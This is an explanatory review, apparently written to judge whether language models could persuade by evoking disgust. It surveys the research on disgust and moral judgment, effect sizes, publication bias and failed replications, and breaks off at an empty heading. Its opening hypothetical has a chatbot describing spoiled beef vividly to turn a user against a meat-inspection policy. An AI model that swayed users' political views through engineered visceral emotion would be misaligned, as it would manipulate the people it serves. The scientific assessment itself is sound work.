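# Can language models persuade by evoking disgust and other visceral emotions?

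## Disgust, persuasion and how effects are measured

Emotional persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do by changing how they feel. Advertisers and campaigners have long practised it, and much of it evokes visceral emotions, which have a strong bodily component, such as disgust, fear or anger. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now write such appeals on request and tailor them to the individual reader. Whether these appeals change moral and political judgments is mostly an old question in moral psychology, where disgust has been studied most closely.

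Suppose a government proposes to halve the number of inspections at meat-packing plants. Someone who mildly favours the plan asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot argues against the plan and describes a contaminated side of beef in detail, including its grey-green sheen, the smell when the cold-room door opens, and the fat that comes away on the inspector's glove. By the end of the conversation, the person opposes the plan.

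A reader who is disgusted by the description also learns from it that spoiled meat turns up in these plants and that inspectors are the ones who find it. Those facts are good reasons to oppose the plan, even for someone who feels no disgust. To attribute the persuasion to disgust, one would need to know that a dry version with the same facts ("inspectors found advanced bacterial spoilage") would have moved the reader less. Even then, the difference could have another cause, since vivid prose may hold attention better or make contamination seem more common than it is.

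So the case for disgust needs a chain of causes. The words produce a feeling, the feeling changes a judgment, and the changed judgment lasts or reaches behaviour, such as a vote or a purchase. If the words never turn the reader's stomach, the later links do not matter. If they do, but the reader would have reached the same verdict anyway, the feeling was a by-product. (Whether an appeal that worked this way would be manipulation, in the sense of bypassing the reader's reasoning, is a further question.)

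Studies of real messages often do not separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the feeling. *Unsustainable, unhealthy, or disgusting?* (Palomo-Vélez, Tybur and Van Vugt, 2018) compared three kinds of message against eating meat. Across three studies, the disgusting messages changed attitudes more than health messages did, and at least as much as messages about animal welfare. But a health message and a disgust message differ in what they assert as well as in how they make people feel. *The Effects of Disgust Messages on Plant-Based Food Choice* (Carfora, Festa and colleagues, 2025) compared messages with no message, a design that cannot separate the two effects either. The physical-disgust message increased the choice of plant-based food only indirectly, by making meat seem less pleasurable.

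### What disgust is

Disgust makes a person want to withdraw from whatever provoked it, often with nausea. According to Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, researchers largely agree on the usual triggers: bodily fluids and waste, decay, filth, animals such as insects and rats, and certain sexual acts. They agree much less on why these things all provoke disgust.

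In *On The Expansion Of Disgust*, Rozin and Haidt defend the view that disgust developed from a system for rejecting bad food. Bitterness is a sign of plant poisons, and from birth humans respond to it, as rats do, with a gape that expels the food. On this account, the system later came to serve other purposes, a process biologists call preadaptation. Disgust spread from bad tastes to faeces and wounds, and eventually to people who behave immorally, with much of the spread due to culture. Rozin and Haidt also propose an "animal reminder" disgust at corpses and gore, which they attribute to discomfort at being reminded that humans are animals and will die.

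Tybur and Lieberman, in *Evaluating distinct evolutionary theories of disgust*, argue for the rival theory that disgust grew out of defences against disease that exist in many species. They note that someone who touches vomit can catch an illness without tasting anything. Other animals also avoid their dead, which is hard to explain if disgust comes from a fear of mortality. Rozin and Haidt concede that pathogens matter more than their early papers allowed, but reply that the sight of a man removing his glass eye is creepy and has little to do with germs. Tybur, Lieberman and colleagues (2013), in *Disgust*, describe wide agreement that disgust evolved to keep people away from disease, but no consensus about its function when the trigger has nothing to do with pathogens, such as an immoral act.

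Persuasive text can in theory evoke disgust, because the disgusting thing need not be present. Darwin's 1872 definition, which Tybur and Lieberman quote in earlier work, already covered things "actually perceived or vividly imagined", and on the disease theory the mere thought of a trigger can be enough. But in both theories the bodily senses, especially taste and smell, have a special role, and a chatbot cannot stimulate them directly.

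Rozin and Haidt point out that in English "disgust" can simply mean "bad". Someone who calls a tax loophole disgusting may be angry but not queasy. This complicates the manipulation check, which measures whether an experiment produced the intended feeling, because a high score on "how disgusted are you?" may reflect disapproval rather than queasiness.

### Why disgust became the test case

Lawrence Kohlberg, who dominated moral psychology before the 1990s, held that people mainly reason their way to moral judgments. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, proposed a social intuitionist model in which a fast, automatic intuition produces the judgment and reasoning comes afterwards, mostly to defend it to other people. Haidt's example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with two forms of contraception and no ill effects.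 Most people say at once that it was wrong, offer reasons that the story has already ruled out, and end up saying they just know. Rationalist critics answer that beliefs about harm influence moral judgments more than the model allows. Fine challenged the model on theoretical grounds in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman tested this claim about harm in 2011 with dilemmas in which a character could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. According to Landy and Goodwin, people's beliefs about which course would do least harm predicted their verdicts better than the balance of disgust and sympathy they felt.

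Haidt holds that moral arguments rarely persuade, and that when they do, they work by triggering new, emotionally charged intuitions in the listener. If he is right, the chatbot's facts cannot be cleanly separated from its description, because the facts also persuade by making the reader feel something. On the rationalist view, the description matters only to the extent that it changes what the reader believes about harm. Everyday food choices do not settle the dispute. Koch, Bolderdijk and van Ittersum observe that consumers typically reject edible insects and lab-grown meat without much thought, and mention specific worries such as "diseases" when asked to explain. That looks like reasoning after the fact, but people who had held the worry all along would give the same answer.

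Disgust seemed suitable for testing whether a feeling can itself change moral judgment, because people can feel it without thinking anyone has done wrong, as when they see a rotting carcass. Landy and Goodwin call disgust "pre-normative" for this reason. If disgust at a carcass made an unrelated theft seem worse, the feeling itself would be the most likely cause. Anger was unsuitable because people usually get angry when they already think somebody has done wrong.

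Experiments of this sort use incidental disgust, which comes from something unrelated to the matter being judged, such as a bad smell in the room. Integral disgust comes from the person, act or policy being judged. The chatbot's description of a side of beef is integral to a debate about meat inspection, but it would be incidental if people read it just before a question about copyright law. Incidental disgust makes for a cleaner experiment because it gives people no relevant reason to change their judgment, as a smell in the room is no reason to condemn a thief. However, persuaders mostly use integral disgust, which they evoke with facts about the matter itself, so the best-controlled evidence concerns a situation that few of them would create.

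Pizarro, Inbar and Helion (2010), in *On disgust and moral judgment*, separated three claims that writers on the subject had tended to run together. Their names are now the elicitation, amplification and moralization hypotheses:

- Elicitation: seeing a moral wrong produces disgust.
- Amplification: feeling disgust makes people judge a wrong more harshly.
- Moralization: disgust alone can make a neutral act seem wrong.

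In the inspection debate, elicitation would mean that a reader who already thinks the plant's owner is negligent comes to feel disgusted by him. Amplification would mean that a reader who mildly disapproves of the plan comes to disapprove strongly. Moralization would mean that a reader who had no objection comes to object only because of disgust.

In elicitation, a moral judgment produces disgust, so evidence for elicitation doesn't show that disgust persuades. Landy and Goodwin still treat it as a precondition for persuasion, because people would have little reason to take disgust as a sign of wrongness if wrongs never disgusted anyone. They find the evidence for elicitation imperfect, though somewhat stronger for purity violations, which are acts that people condemn as defiling or degrading whether or not they harm anyone.

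Moralization is the boldest claim, and Pizarro and colleagues thought it had the least support. Most people find eating pig brains or picking one's nose in private disgusting but not immoral. Pizarro and colleagues suggested a narrower version, in which disgust moralizes only behaviour that people already disapprove of for other reasons, such as smoking. They also noticed a gap in the evidence for amplification. If an experiment collects only moral ratings, researchers cannot distinguish a specifically moral effect from general negativity, which might equally lower ratings of a stranger's looks or job performance. The distinction matters more for theories of morality than for a persuader, who needs only to make people more negative about the policy.

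### How large is an effect?

Studies measure judgments on different scales, so researchers convert their results to a standardized effect size, usually d:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of one person's score from the average. Suppose readers rate their support for the inspection plan from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25. Readers of the dry version average 50, and readers of the vivid version average 40. The gap is 10 points, so d is 10/25, or 0.40. Trials of persuasive chatbots tend to report the raw gap on such a scale, in percentage points (pp).

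By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the reader of the vivid version will be the more opposed of the two about 61% of the time when d is 0.40, and 53% of the time when d is 0.11. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Some papers report Hedges' g, which is d with a correction for small samples. The correction is about 2% in a study of 40 people, so g and d are close enough to compare directly.

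Other studies compare no groups and report a correlation, r. The usual conversion is:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

*Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) pooled 512 results on disgust sensitivity, a questionnaire measure of how easily and strongly a person feels disgust. Its correlation with moral condemnation was 0.23, which converts to a d of about 0.47 (0.46/0.973). That formula is meant for comparing two groups of equal size, and *Converting from d to r to z* (Pustejovsky, 2014) explains that the right method depends on the study's design. Splitting the same people at the median disgust sensitivity score would give a difference between the halves closer to 0.37, assuming normally distributed scores. Converting the correlation to d also does not show that disgust sensitivity causes moral condemnation.

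Effect size also determines how many people a study needs. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two equal groups, the number of people in each is then about:

n = 15.7 / d²

The sample size needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of d, so an effect half as large needs four times the sample. A d of 0.40 requires about 98 people per group, and a d of 0.11 about 1,300. Both values are estimates of the amplification effect. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025) reported 0.40 in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, which included correlational studies and only published work. Landy and Goodwin arrived at 0.11 by pooling only experiments, including unpublished ones they sought out.

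Studies need even more participants when a passage changes judgment indirectly, by first causing disgust. Suppose a vivid passage raises disgust by 0.8 standard deviations, which is a lot, and each standard deviation of disgust makes judgments harsher by 0.2 standard deviations. If disgust is the only route, the passage shifts judgment by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 standard deviations, and a study needs more than 600 people per group to detect it. These numbers are invented, but the same multiplication applies whenever a passage works this way, so it can disgust readers strongly and still barely change their judgments.

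### Publication bias

Publication bias arises because positive results are published more often than null ones. It hides null results and, when studies are small, also inflates the published effects. An experiment with 30 people per group reaches statistical significance only if it finds a d of about 0.52 or more. If the true effect is 0.11, such an experiment has roughly a 7% chance of a significant result, and any significant result in the right direction will be at least about 4.7 times the true effect. People who read only the significant results will therefore overestimate both the size of the effect and how easy it is to detect.

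The standard way to look for publication bias is a funnel plot, which shows each study as a dot, with effect size on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. Large studies cluster near the true value at the top and small ones scatter widely below, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one lower corner is empty. Landy and Goodwin found this lopsided shape in the 31 published experiments on incidental disgust, with too many small studies on the favourable side.

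Trim-and-fill estimates what the average would be if the plot were symmetrical. It removes the most extreme studies on the crowded side until the rest balance, finds the centre of those that remain, then restores the removed studies and adds an invented mirror image of each across that centre. For the published disgust experiments, it added ten invented studies, and the average d fell from 0.17 to −0.01.

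Researchers dispute how far to trust that correction. The psychologists behind the methods blog Data Colada found that trim-and-fill works well only when few studies are missing, and corrects far too little when the bias is severe. *Trim and fill just doesn't work* (2017) reports a similar result from simulations of hundreds of thousands of research literatures by Evan Carter, Felix Schönbrodt, Will Gervais and a colleague. When the true effect is zero, the method does not bring the estimate down to zero. This criticism doesn't help the case for amplification, because it implies that corrected estimates are usually still too high.

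On the other side, Data Colada argues that a funnel plot is valid only if researchers choose their sample sizes at random. In practice, researchers who expect a strong effect, for instance from a foul-tasting drink, may sensibly recruit fewer people. The plot is then lopsided even though no results were hidden, and the studies that trim and fill adds correct for a bias that was never there. Landy and Goodwin also used a version of the method that generally adds more studies than the original does. *Funnel Plot with Trim and Fill*, in the documentation for the statistics package metafor, gives advice that seems about right, which is to use the method to check how sensitive a result is to one form of bias and not to treat its output as a more valid estimate.

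Better evidence comes from comparing published studies with unpublished ones, which does not depend on the shape of a plot. Landy and Goodwin asked researchers for unpublished experiments and obtained 19 on amplification. These had an average d of 0.03, compared with 0.17 for the published ones. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .09), and some of the 19 may have gone unpublished because they were poor.

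## Can written words make a reader feel disgust?

Written words can disgust people, though usually less than film or pictures do. Psychologists have used text to evoke disgust for decades, because they often need to put volunteers into an emotional state before measuring something else. In a typical script, the reader imagines entering a public toilet and finding the bowl full of diarrhoea. Readers report more disgust afterwards than before, and some laboratories have also recorded more saliva and a faster heartbeat.

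### How text compares with other methods

*The manipulation of affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020) pooled 874 samples, with 53,509 participants, to estimate how well researchers can induce emotions. The average effect was 1.32 standard deviations, about twelve times Landy and Goodwin's estimate for the effect of disgust on moral judgment, which suggests that feelings are much easier to change than moral judgments. Negative emotions were easier to induce than positive ones, with effects of 1.59 and 0.91, according to *Inducing Positive Affect and Orientations to Happiness* (Mageras, McGinn and Quigley, 2026).

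How strongly an experiment evokes emotion depends heavily on the method. The pooled studies used film, pictures, stories, smells, recalled memories and several other techniques. Krans, Hilgefort and Lobbestael (2026), in *Experimental Research on Schema Modes*, note that film clips with instructions were the strongest method, eight times as effective as cartoons, the weakest. The instructions tell viewers what to feel, and some viewers may just report what the experimenter seems to want. They add that attempts to induce emotion seem to work better when researchers are open about their purpose. A persuasive chatbot would rarely say it was trying to make someone queasy, so laboratory averages probably overstate what it could do.

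People also use chatbots on their own devices, where they are easily distracted. When Mageras and colleagues showed film clips online to make people happier, the effect size was only 0.43, and a sizeable share of viewers reported no increase in happiness. Happiness is harder to induce than negative emotions, so this result is only a rough guide to disgust.

There is less evidence on text alone. *How does this make you feel?*, a comparison of methods for inducing emotion, cites an early meta-analysis in which films and stories had the strongest effects. That meta-analysis put films and stories in a single category and looked at elation and depression, so it doesn't show that stories work as well as films, or that either is good at producing disgust.

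In direct comparisons, pictures evoke more disgust than written scripts, and scripts evoke about as much as recalled memories. Bad smells and bitter drinks also raise reported disgust, although the bodily responses are less consistent. *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* (Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2019) pooled 45 studies and found that negative film clips shifted ratings of pleasantness by about 1.5 standard deviations.

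A model that can generate images or speech therefore has stronger methods available than one limited to text. It is less clear whether combining methods helps. *How does this make you feel?* describes experiments in which pictures with music produced more emotion than either alone, but Krans and colleagues report that reviews have found little and inconsistent evidence that combinations do better. They advise researchers to pilot each new combination rather than assume that the effects add up.

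### Asking people to remember something disgusting

A chatbot can ask users to remember something disgusting instead of describing it to them. Sato and Sugiura used a similar task in 2014, asking some Japanese students to write about a disgusting experience and others to describe an ordinary class. Those who wrote about disgust then judged wrongdoing much more harshly (d = 0.88).

In *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023) repeated the experiment online with 498 adults. They told participants that the tasks belonged to two unrelated studies, one on memory and one on impressions of behaviour. For six minutes, half the participants wrote about a time when something disgusting, such as a filthy bathroom or rotten food, had made them want to vomit. The other half wrote about what they had done at home the day before. Everyone rated how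 wrong the behaviour was in 16 short scenarios, then rated their own mood.

The manipulation check failed. On a scale from 1 to 7, the disgust group averaged 3.72 for feeling disgusted and the control group 3.87, a difference well within chance (p = .37). The groups also judged the scenarios similarly, with d ranging from −0.05 to 0.03 across four categories of scenario. These results are hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.88. But they are weak evidence about whether disgust changes judgment, because the writing task did not measurably increase disgust.

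The task may still have disgusted some participants at the time. They rated their mood only after reading all the scenarios, one of which involved pushing a man in front of a trolley. Even people who had written about things like brushing their teeth scored near the middle of the disgust scale, so the scenarios may have raised the ratings in both groups and hidden an earlier difference. Matsuo and colleagues waited because asking earlier might have led people to attribute their feelings to the writing task and discount them when judging the scenarios.

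Matsuo and colleagues suggest other explanations, including inattentive participants and a weak method. As evidence of a weak method, they compare the difference in their manipulation check (0.08) with Landy and Goodwin's estimate for imagined disgust (0.04). The two figures aren't comparable, because the second measures how much imagined disgust changed moral judgments, not how disgusted people felt. Still, another Japanese experiment, by Kudo in 2019, also failed to induce disgust. *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation*, a meta-analysis of memory-based methods, found too few studies of negative memories to test whether the type of prompt matters.

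### Accusing a politician

The toilet and the rotten food are physically disgusting, but political attacks more often accuse an opponent of a moral failing. Bakker, Schumacher and Homan (2020), in *Yikes! Are we disgusted by politicians?*, tested whether such accusations also produce disgust. They showed 108 people in the Netherlands photographs of party leaders, both alone and with an accusation that the leader had shared classified information or taken a luxury holiday. Participants rated their emotions, and electrodes recorded the activity of the levator labii, a muscle that raises the upper lip when people make a disgusted face.

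The averages below come from the study's appendix. The researchers chose the first muscle score before collecting data. They added the second, which limits the influence of extreme readings, as an exploratory measure.

| What participants saw | Reported disgust (0–100) | Reported anger (0–100) | Muscle, planned score | Muscle, exploratory score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party's leader | 10.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
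| Own party's leader, accused | 43.7 | 36.3 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Opposing leader | 50.3 | 38.9 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Opposing leader, accused | 55.8 | 44.3 | 7.8 | 6.7 |

Accusing a participant's own leader raised reported disgust by 34 points, but muscle activity rose only slightly on the planned score and not at all on the exploratory one. Bakker and colleagues describe "suggestive evidence" that accusations increased muscle activity more for people's own leaders than for opposing ones. On the exploratory score, however, this difference arose entirely because the response to opposing leaders fell when they were accused, which is not what one would expect if accusations caused disgust.

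But the muscle recordings were too insensitive to establish whether readers felt disgust. The same participants also looked at pictures of faeces, vomit and worms, which raised their reported disgust by 54 to 57 points compared with a neutral object. The planned muscle score showed no reliable response to any of the three, and the exploratory score showed one only for vomit and worms. Bakker and colleagues also found that people differed in whether their reaction showed in the muscle or in their ratings, so a person whose face doesn't move may still be disgusted.

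### What people mean by "disgusted"

The ratings have a different weakness, because people also call things disgusting when they are angry but not queasy. Neither a leaked document nor a luxury holiday is likely to make anyone queasy. In the Dutch study, anger rose almost as much as disgust, and people who rated one highly generally rated the other highly too, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.79. Much of the 34-point rise could therefore be disapproval.

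The overlap works in the other direction too. *On the Validity of the Autobiographical Emotional Memory Task for Emotion Induction* reports an experiment in which people who wrote about an experience that had angered them also became more disgusted and sadder. (A 2020 experiment, described in a later section, induced anger but not disgust.) Another study found that a wide range of moral offences provoked disgust, but according to Landy and Goodwin this may be due to the wording of the question, since participants rated how "morally disgusted" they felt and not simply how "disgusted".

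Salvo and colleagues combined 78 studies of whether moral violations cause disgust and found a medium effect (g = 0.55), though results varied enormously between studies. They raise the same doubt about whether "moral disgust" is merely a linguistic artifact.

Some evidence suggests that reading about a moral violation can make people feel literal disgust. Landy and Goodwin describe experiments in which Jones and Fitness asked people who had read about a violation to complete fragments such as REVOL_ING. They chose words like "revolting" over "revolving" more often than other participants did. This shows only that they had disgust in mind, as they also would if they were angry and thought of anger as disgust. Anger less easily explains a second result. When offered a gift to take home, participants who had read about a violation were more likely to pick a cleaning product, as though they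 felt dirty.

Other researchers have asked about bodily disgust directly. *Republicans and Democrats feel grossed out and nauseated by each other*, a PsyPost news article, describes three studies with 915 participants on whether political opponents physically disgust people. Words like "nauseated" are harder to confuse with anger, although people also use them to exaggerate ("his speech made me sick").

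Facial expressions seem to offer evidence of disgust that doesn't depend on the words people use for it. Chapman and colleagues studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Unfair offers produced facial movements typical of disgust rather than anger, and these movements predicted who would reject the offer. Royzman and Kurzban reply that such an expression may be a deliberate signal of disapproval rather than a direct sign of what the person feels. Someone might wrinkle their nose at a stingy offer to tell the other player that it stinks, much as they would in words. Chapman and Anderson dispute this, and Landy and Goodwin leave the matter open.

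The evidence that vivid descriptions of filth in persuasive text cause physical disgust is stronger than the evidence that moral accusations do. Consistent with this, *Are Members of Political Out-Groups More Morally or Physically Disgusting?* cites earlier research that linked physical disgust to concrete thinking and moral disgust to abstract thinking. A chatbot that describes the fat coming off on the inspector's glove is more likely to make a reader feel physical disgust than one that calls the plant's owner a disgrace.

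### What a check on a written passage must separate

Suppose researchers compare the vivid passage about contaminated beef with the dry version, and readers of the vivid one score 15 points higher on "disgusted". The extra points could reflect queasiness, anger at the owner, or simply a worse mood. Quigley and co-authors argue in a methods chapter that anyone making a claim about a particular emotion must rule out a mere change in how unpleasant or aroused people feel. So the researchers should also ask readers how nauseated, angry, sad and tense they are. If nausea rises by 14 points and anger by 3, the passage probably caused bodily disgust. If those numbers are reversed, it mostly made readers angry. Studies in which readers rate emotional text written by language models need the same checks.

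Researchers also have to separate disgust from what readers have learned. *Did that scare you?*, a guide for political scientists, recommends manipulations that isolate an emotion from other emotions and from cognition. Even if both versions of a text give the same facts, researchers should ask readers how common they think contamination is.

Bodily measures can support the ratings but cannot replace them. A meta-analysis by Siegel (2018) found that no emotion maps one-to-one onto a pattern of responses in the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and sweating, so researchers cannot tell from a racing heart whether a reader is disgusted or frightened. The stomach may be more informative. *Ingestible pills reveal gastric correlates of emotions* describes an experiment in which participants watched disgusting, frightening, sad and happy film clips while sensors they had swallowed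 took readings. Before using any such measure on text, researchers should confirm that it detects the reaction to something plainly disgusting. The planned muscle score in the Dutch study failed this test.

Researchers must also decide when to ask readers about their feelings. Asking right after the passage may draw attention to those feelings and change the judgments that follow, while asking later may miss a feeling that has faded. Researchers can avoid both problems by randomly assigning some readers to rate their emotions immediately and others to go straight to the policy question, but then they cannot tell whether the readers who felt most disgusted were also the ones who changed their minds.

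## Does unrelated disgust make moral judgments harsher?

Unrelated disgust probably makes moral judgments only very slightly harsher, if at all. Early experiments reported large effects from bad smells, bitter drinks and revolting film clips, but most had few participants, and larger replications have found little or no effect. Two meta-analyses give different estimates of the average effect, mainly because they pool different kinds of study.

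### The founding experiments

Wheatley and Haidt published the first of these experiments in 2005. They hypnotized volunteers and suggested that they would feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The volunteers then rated the behaviour in short stories about wrongdoing, half of which contained the trigger word. They judged the same behaviour more immoral when the story contained the word. Landy and Goodwin put the effect at d = 0.53 in the first experiment, with 45 volunteers, and 0.25 in the second, with 63. The second experiment also included behaviour that was not wrong, and the trigger word made that seem worse too (d = 0.81).

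The usual explanation is misattribution. People judge an act partly by how they feel when they think about it, and someone who is already disgusted may mistake that feeling for a reaction to the act. If this is right, the effect should shrink when people know where the feeling came from.

Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Jordan used more everyday sources of disgust in 2008. In their first experiment, with 120 people, those who smelled a novelty "fart spray" rated a range of wrongs as more immoral than those who did not (d = 0.75). In the second, 43 people filled in the questionnaire at either a clean desk or a stained, sticky one. According to the lecture notes *Moral Intuitions and Emotions*, the dirty desk also stood near an overflowing bin, with used pizza boxes and dirty-looking tissues. In the third, 69 people were asked to write about a memory, and for some it had to be a physically disgusting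 one. In the fourth, 133 people were shown a film clip, and some saw the scene in *Trainspotting* where a drug addict digs through a filthy toilet.

The last three effects were small when averaged over all participants (0.13, 0.04 and 0.27). Schnall and colleagues found harsher judgments only among people with high "private body consciousness", a tendency to attend to one's own bodily sensations.

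In another experiment that year, Schnall, Benton and Harvey showed 43 participants the toilet scene, then had some of them wash their hands to try to remove their disgust. Those who washed judged wrongdoing less harshly (d = 0.85), apparently because they felt less disgusted.

Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz reported the most striking result in 2011. Their 57 participants drank Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive aid), berry punch or water while judging six wrongs, including a man eating his dead dog and a congressman taking bribes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 78 after the bitters, 62 after water and 60 after punch. The difference between bitters and water is an effect size (d) of 1.09, about ten times Landy and Goodwin's pooled estimate. With an effect that large, there is a 78% chance that a random person who drank the bitters would judge more harshly than a random person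 who drank water.

The experiment was too small to support such a precise figure. With about 19 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true d was about 0.9. The dirty-desk experiment, with about 21 per group, had a similar limit.

### What larger repetitions found

The bitter-drink experiment has had the most thorough retest. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) pooled 11 repetitions from eight universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants. Volunteer psychologists reviewed each laboratory's materials and a video of its procedure. Participants were told that the study was about whether arm movements interfere with thinking. They drank one serving "as if drinking a shot", judged half the stories, then drank another and judged the rest.

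People found the bitters disgusting, rating them 5.8 out of 7, compared with 1.4 for water. But average wrongness ratings were similar, at 70.7 after bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch. The standardized effect of the bitters was 0.10 compared with water (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.26) and −0.05 compared with punch (−0.19 to 0.09).

If disgust makes moral judgments harsher, people should judge more harshly after bitters than after punch, which tastes pleasant. In a regression on individual participants, Ghelfi and colleagues found significantly harsher judgments after bitters than after water, but not than after punch. They suggest that drinking anything with a flavour might explain the difference from water. Ratings of the six stories were only weakly correlated, which makes an effect on the average harder to detect, but no single story showed harsher ratings after bitters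 than after both other drinks.

Other founding results have fared no better. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated the hand-washing experiment in 2014 with 126 people, three times as many as in the original. Washing made no difference (d = −0.02), although the study had a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. In 2016 Johnson and other colleagues repeated the experiment on recalled experiences, and *Moral Intuitions and Emotions* describes the result as a convincing failure to replicate.

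The table compares the original experiments with later ones that used the same or a similar source of disgust. The sample sizes and most of the effects come from Landy and Goodwin, except those for the later bitter-drink studies.

| Source of disgust | Founding experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 45 people, d = 0.53; 63 people, d = 0.25 | David and Olatunji: 61 people, d = 0.11 |
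| Foul smell | 120 people, d = 0.75 | Ugazio, Lamm and Singer: 58 people, d = 0.10 |
| Dirty desk | 43 people, d = 0.13 | Argo: 92 people, d = 0.47; 76 people, d = −0.22 |
| Toilet scene | 133 people, d = 0.27 | Horberg and colleagues: 122 people, d = 0.29 |
| Washing after the toilet scene | 43 people, d = 0.85 | Johnson and colleagues: 126 people, d = −0.02 |
| Bitter drink against water | 54 people after exclusions, d = 1.09 | Ghelfi and colleagues: 1,137 people across all three drinks, g = 0.10 |

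Some of these studies repeated the originals only loosely. David and Olatunji trained people to associate the word "part" with disgust instead of hypnotizing them, and Argo asked whether it was acceptable to kill one person to save several. The studies that repeated the smell and trigger-word experiments were also too small to rule out a modest effect. But failure to cause disgust is not a good general explanation for the null results, because nearly all the published studies in Landy and Goodwin's review that found no effect reported manipulation checks showing that they had caused disgust.

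### Disgust, disapproval or discomfort

The toilet scene is the only original method in the table that had a similar effect when tested again. But it is a poor test of disgust because it shows a drug addict, and viewers may disapprove of him as well as feel sick. That disapproval may lead them to judge the next person more harshly.

Landy and Goodwin think this problem affects most of the literature. Someone seated at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it. Even a disgusting photograph could provoke some disapproval, because the experimenter chose to upset people without warning. They therefore treat their estimate of 0.11 as an upper limit. Case, Oaten and Stevenson avoided part of the problem by using pictures without human actors, such as rotting animals and insects on food. In two experiments with 63 and 82 people, judgments after these pictures did not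 differ reliably from judgments after neutral or merely unpleasant ones.

Feeling bad in general might also make moral judgments harsher. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) tested this by having 77 students judge wrongdoing with a gloved hand in lukewarm water, ice water, or a mixture of soup, black beans and fried gluten that the researchers said was real vomit. For moderate wrongs, such as lying to a good friend, the average rating out of 7 was 3.4 with lukewarm water, 3.6 with the fake vomit and 4.1 with ice water. Only the ice water made people reliably harsher than the lukewarm water did.

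Ice water had caused more discomfort than the vomit had disgust, so the intensity of the feeling could explain the result. In a second experiment, Olatunji and colleagues removed the gloves, which made the two feelings more equal in strength. The 61 participants gave similar ratings of wrongness in all three conditions. With only about 20 people per group, the experiment could not detect a small effect, but its result is evidence against the idea that strong disgust reliably produces harsh judgments.

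### Why two meta-analyses disagree

Landy and Goodwin's average effect of 0.11 comes from 50 experiments and has a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. An effect of that size explains about 0.3% of the variation in people's moral judgments. The two largest effects came from experiments in which people rejected unfair offers of money, and these had only 45 and 30 participants. Without the three experiments on economic games, the average falls to 0.08.

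Salvo and colleagues' average of 0.40 comes from 101 studies with 18,180 participants. Much of the gap comes from the studies that measured disgust sensitivity, a lasting trait. Those 40 studies averaged 0.54, and the other 61 averaged 0.30. A correlation with a trait is weak evidence of how making someone feel disgusted affects their moral judgments.

Even the 0.30 figure draws partly on correlational studies. Salvo and colleagues included 49 correlational studies in this analysis, but only 40 studies measured the trait, so at least nine of the other 61 must also be correlational.

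Their breakdown by method gives a lower average. Of the studies of temporary disgust, 17 used sensory sources such as tastes, smells and pictures, and averaged 0.41. Another seven used dirty surroundings and averaged 0.05, and 21 used washing or reminders of cleanliness and averaged 0.00. A simple average over these 45 studies is about 0.16, almost the same as Landy and Goodwin's 0.17 for published experiments. The other 16 studies would have to average about 0.7 to bring the overall average up to 0.30. This arithmetic ignores the weights a meta-analysis gives each study, but those weights are fairly equal when results vary this much.

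The two teams also made different choices about what to count:

- Salvo and colleagues used only peer-reviewed work in English, so they missed the unpublished experiments that lower Landy and Goodwin's average.
- Salvo and colleagues counted outcomes such as prejudice, religiosity and political orientation. Landy and Goodwin excluded studies of how much people liked other groups, because they did not consider this a purely moral judgment.
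- When a study covered several kinds of wrong, Salvo and colleagues generally chose one on theoretical grounds, often a violation of authority. Landy and Goodwin combined them.

Salvo and colleagues' list includes the original bitter-drink experiment but not the 11 repetitions, although these came out before their search ended in October 2021. Adding 11 results of 0.10 to the 17 sensory studies would lower the simple average from 0.41 to about 0.29. The list also lacks Johnson and colleagues' 2016 replication, the imitation-vomit experiments and Ugazio's repetition of the foul smell. But it also leaves out Harlé and Sanfey's finding that people rejected more unfair offers after disgusting videos (d = 0.46), so not every omission favours a large effect.

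Salvo and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias, but combining trait studies with experiments could hide bias among the experiments. The trait studies had larger effects and larger samples, averaging about 280 people, compared with about 115 in the other studies. Publication bias produces the opposite pattern, with larger effects in smaller studies, so the two patterns could cancel out.

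#### What heterogeneity near 90% means

Results differ partly because each study happens to recruit different people. The statistic I² estimates the share of the variation that this kind of chance doesn't explain. Salvo and colleagues report an I² of about 90%, so only about a tenth of the variation is what we would expect if every study measured the same effect. The rest could come from differences in method, in the kinds of participants or in how well the researchers ran the study.

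A rough calculation from the published confidence interval puts the standard deviation of the true effects at about 0.46, a spread that I² does not show. A new study drawn from the same mixture could then have a true effect between about −0.5 and 1.3, so the average of 0.40 does not reliably predict the effect of any particular smell or film. Landy and Goodwin's experiments vary less, with an I² of about 66%, but the same calculation still gives a range from about −0.3 to 0.6. Disgust could therefore still matter under some conditions, though researchers would need to identify them in advance.

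#### Which kinds of disgust had larger effects

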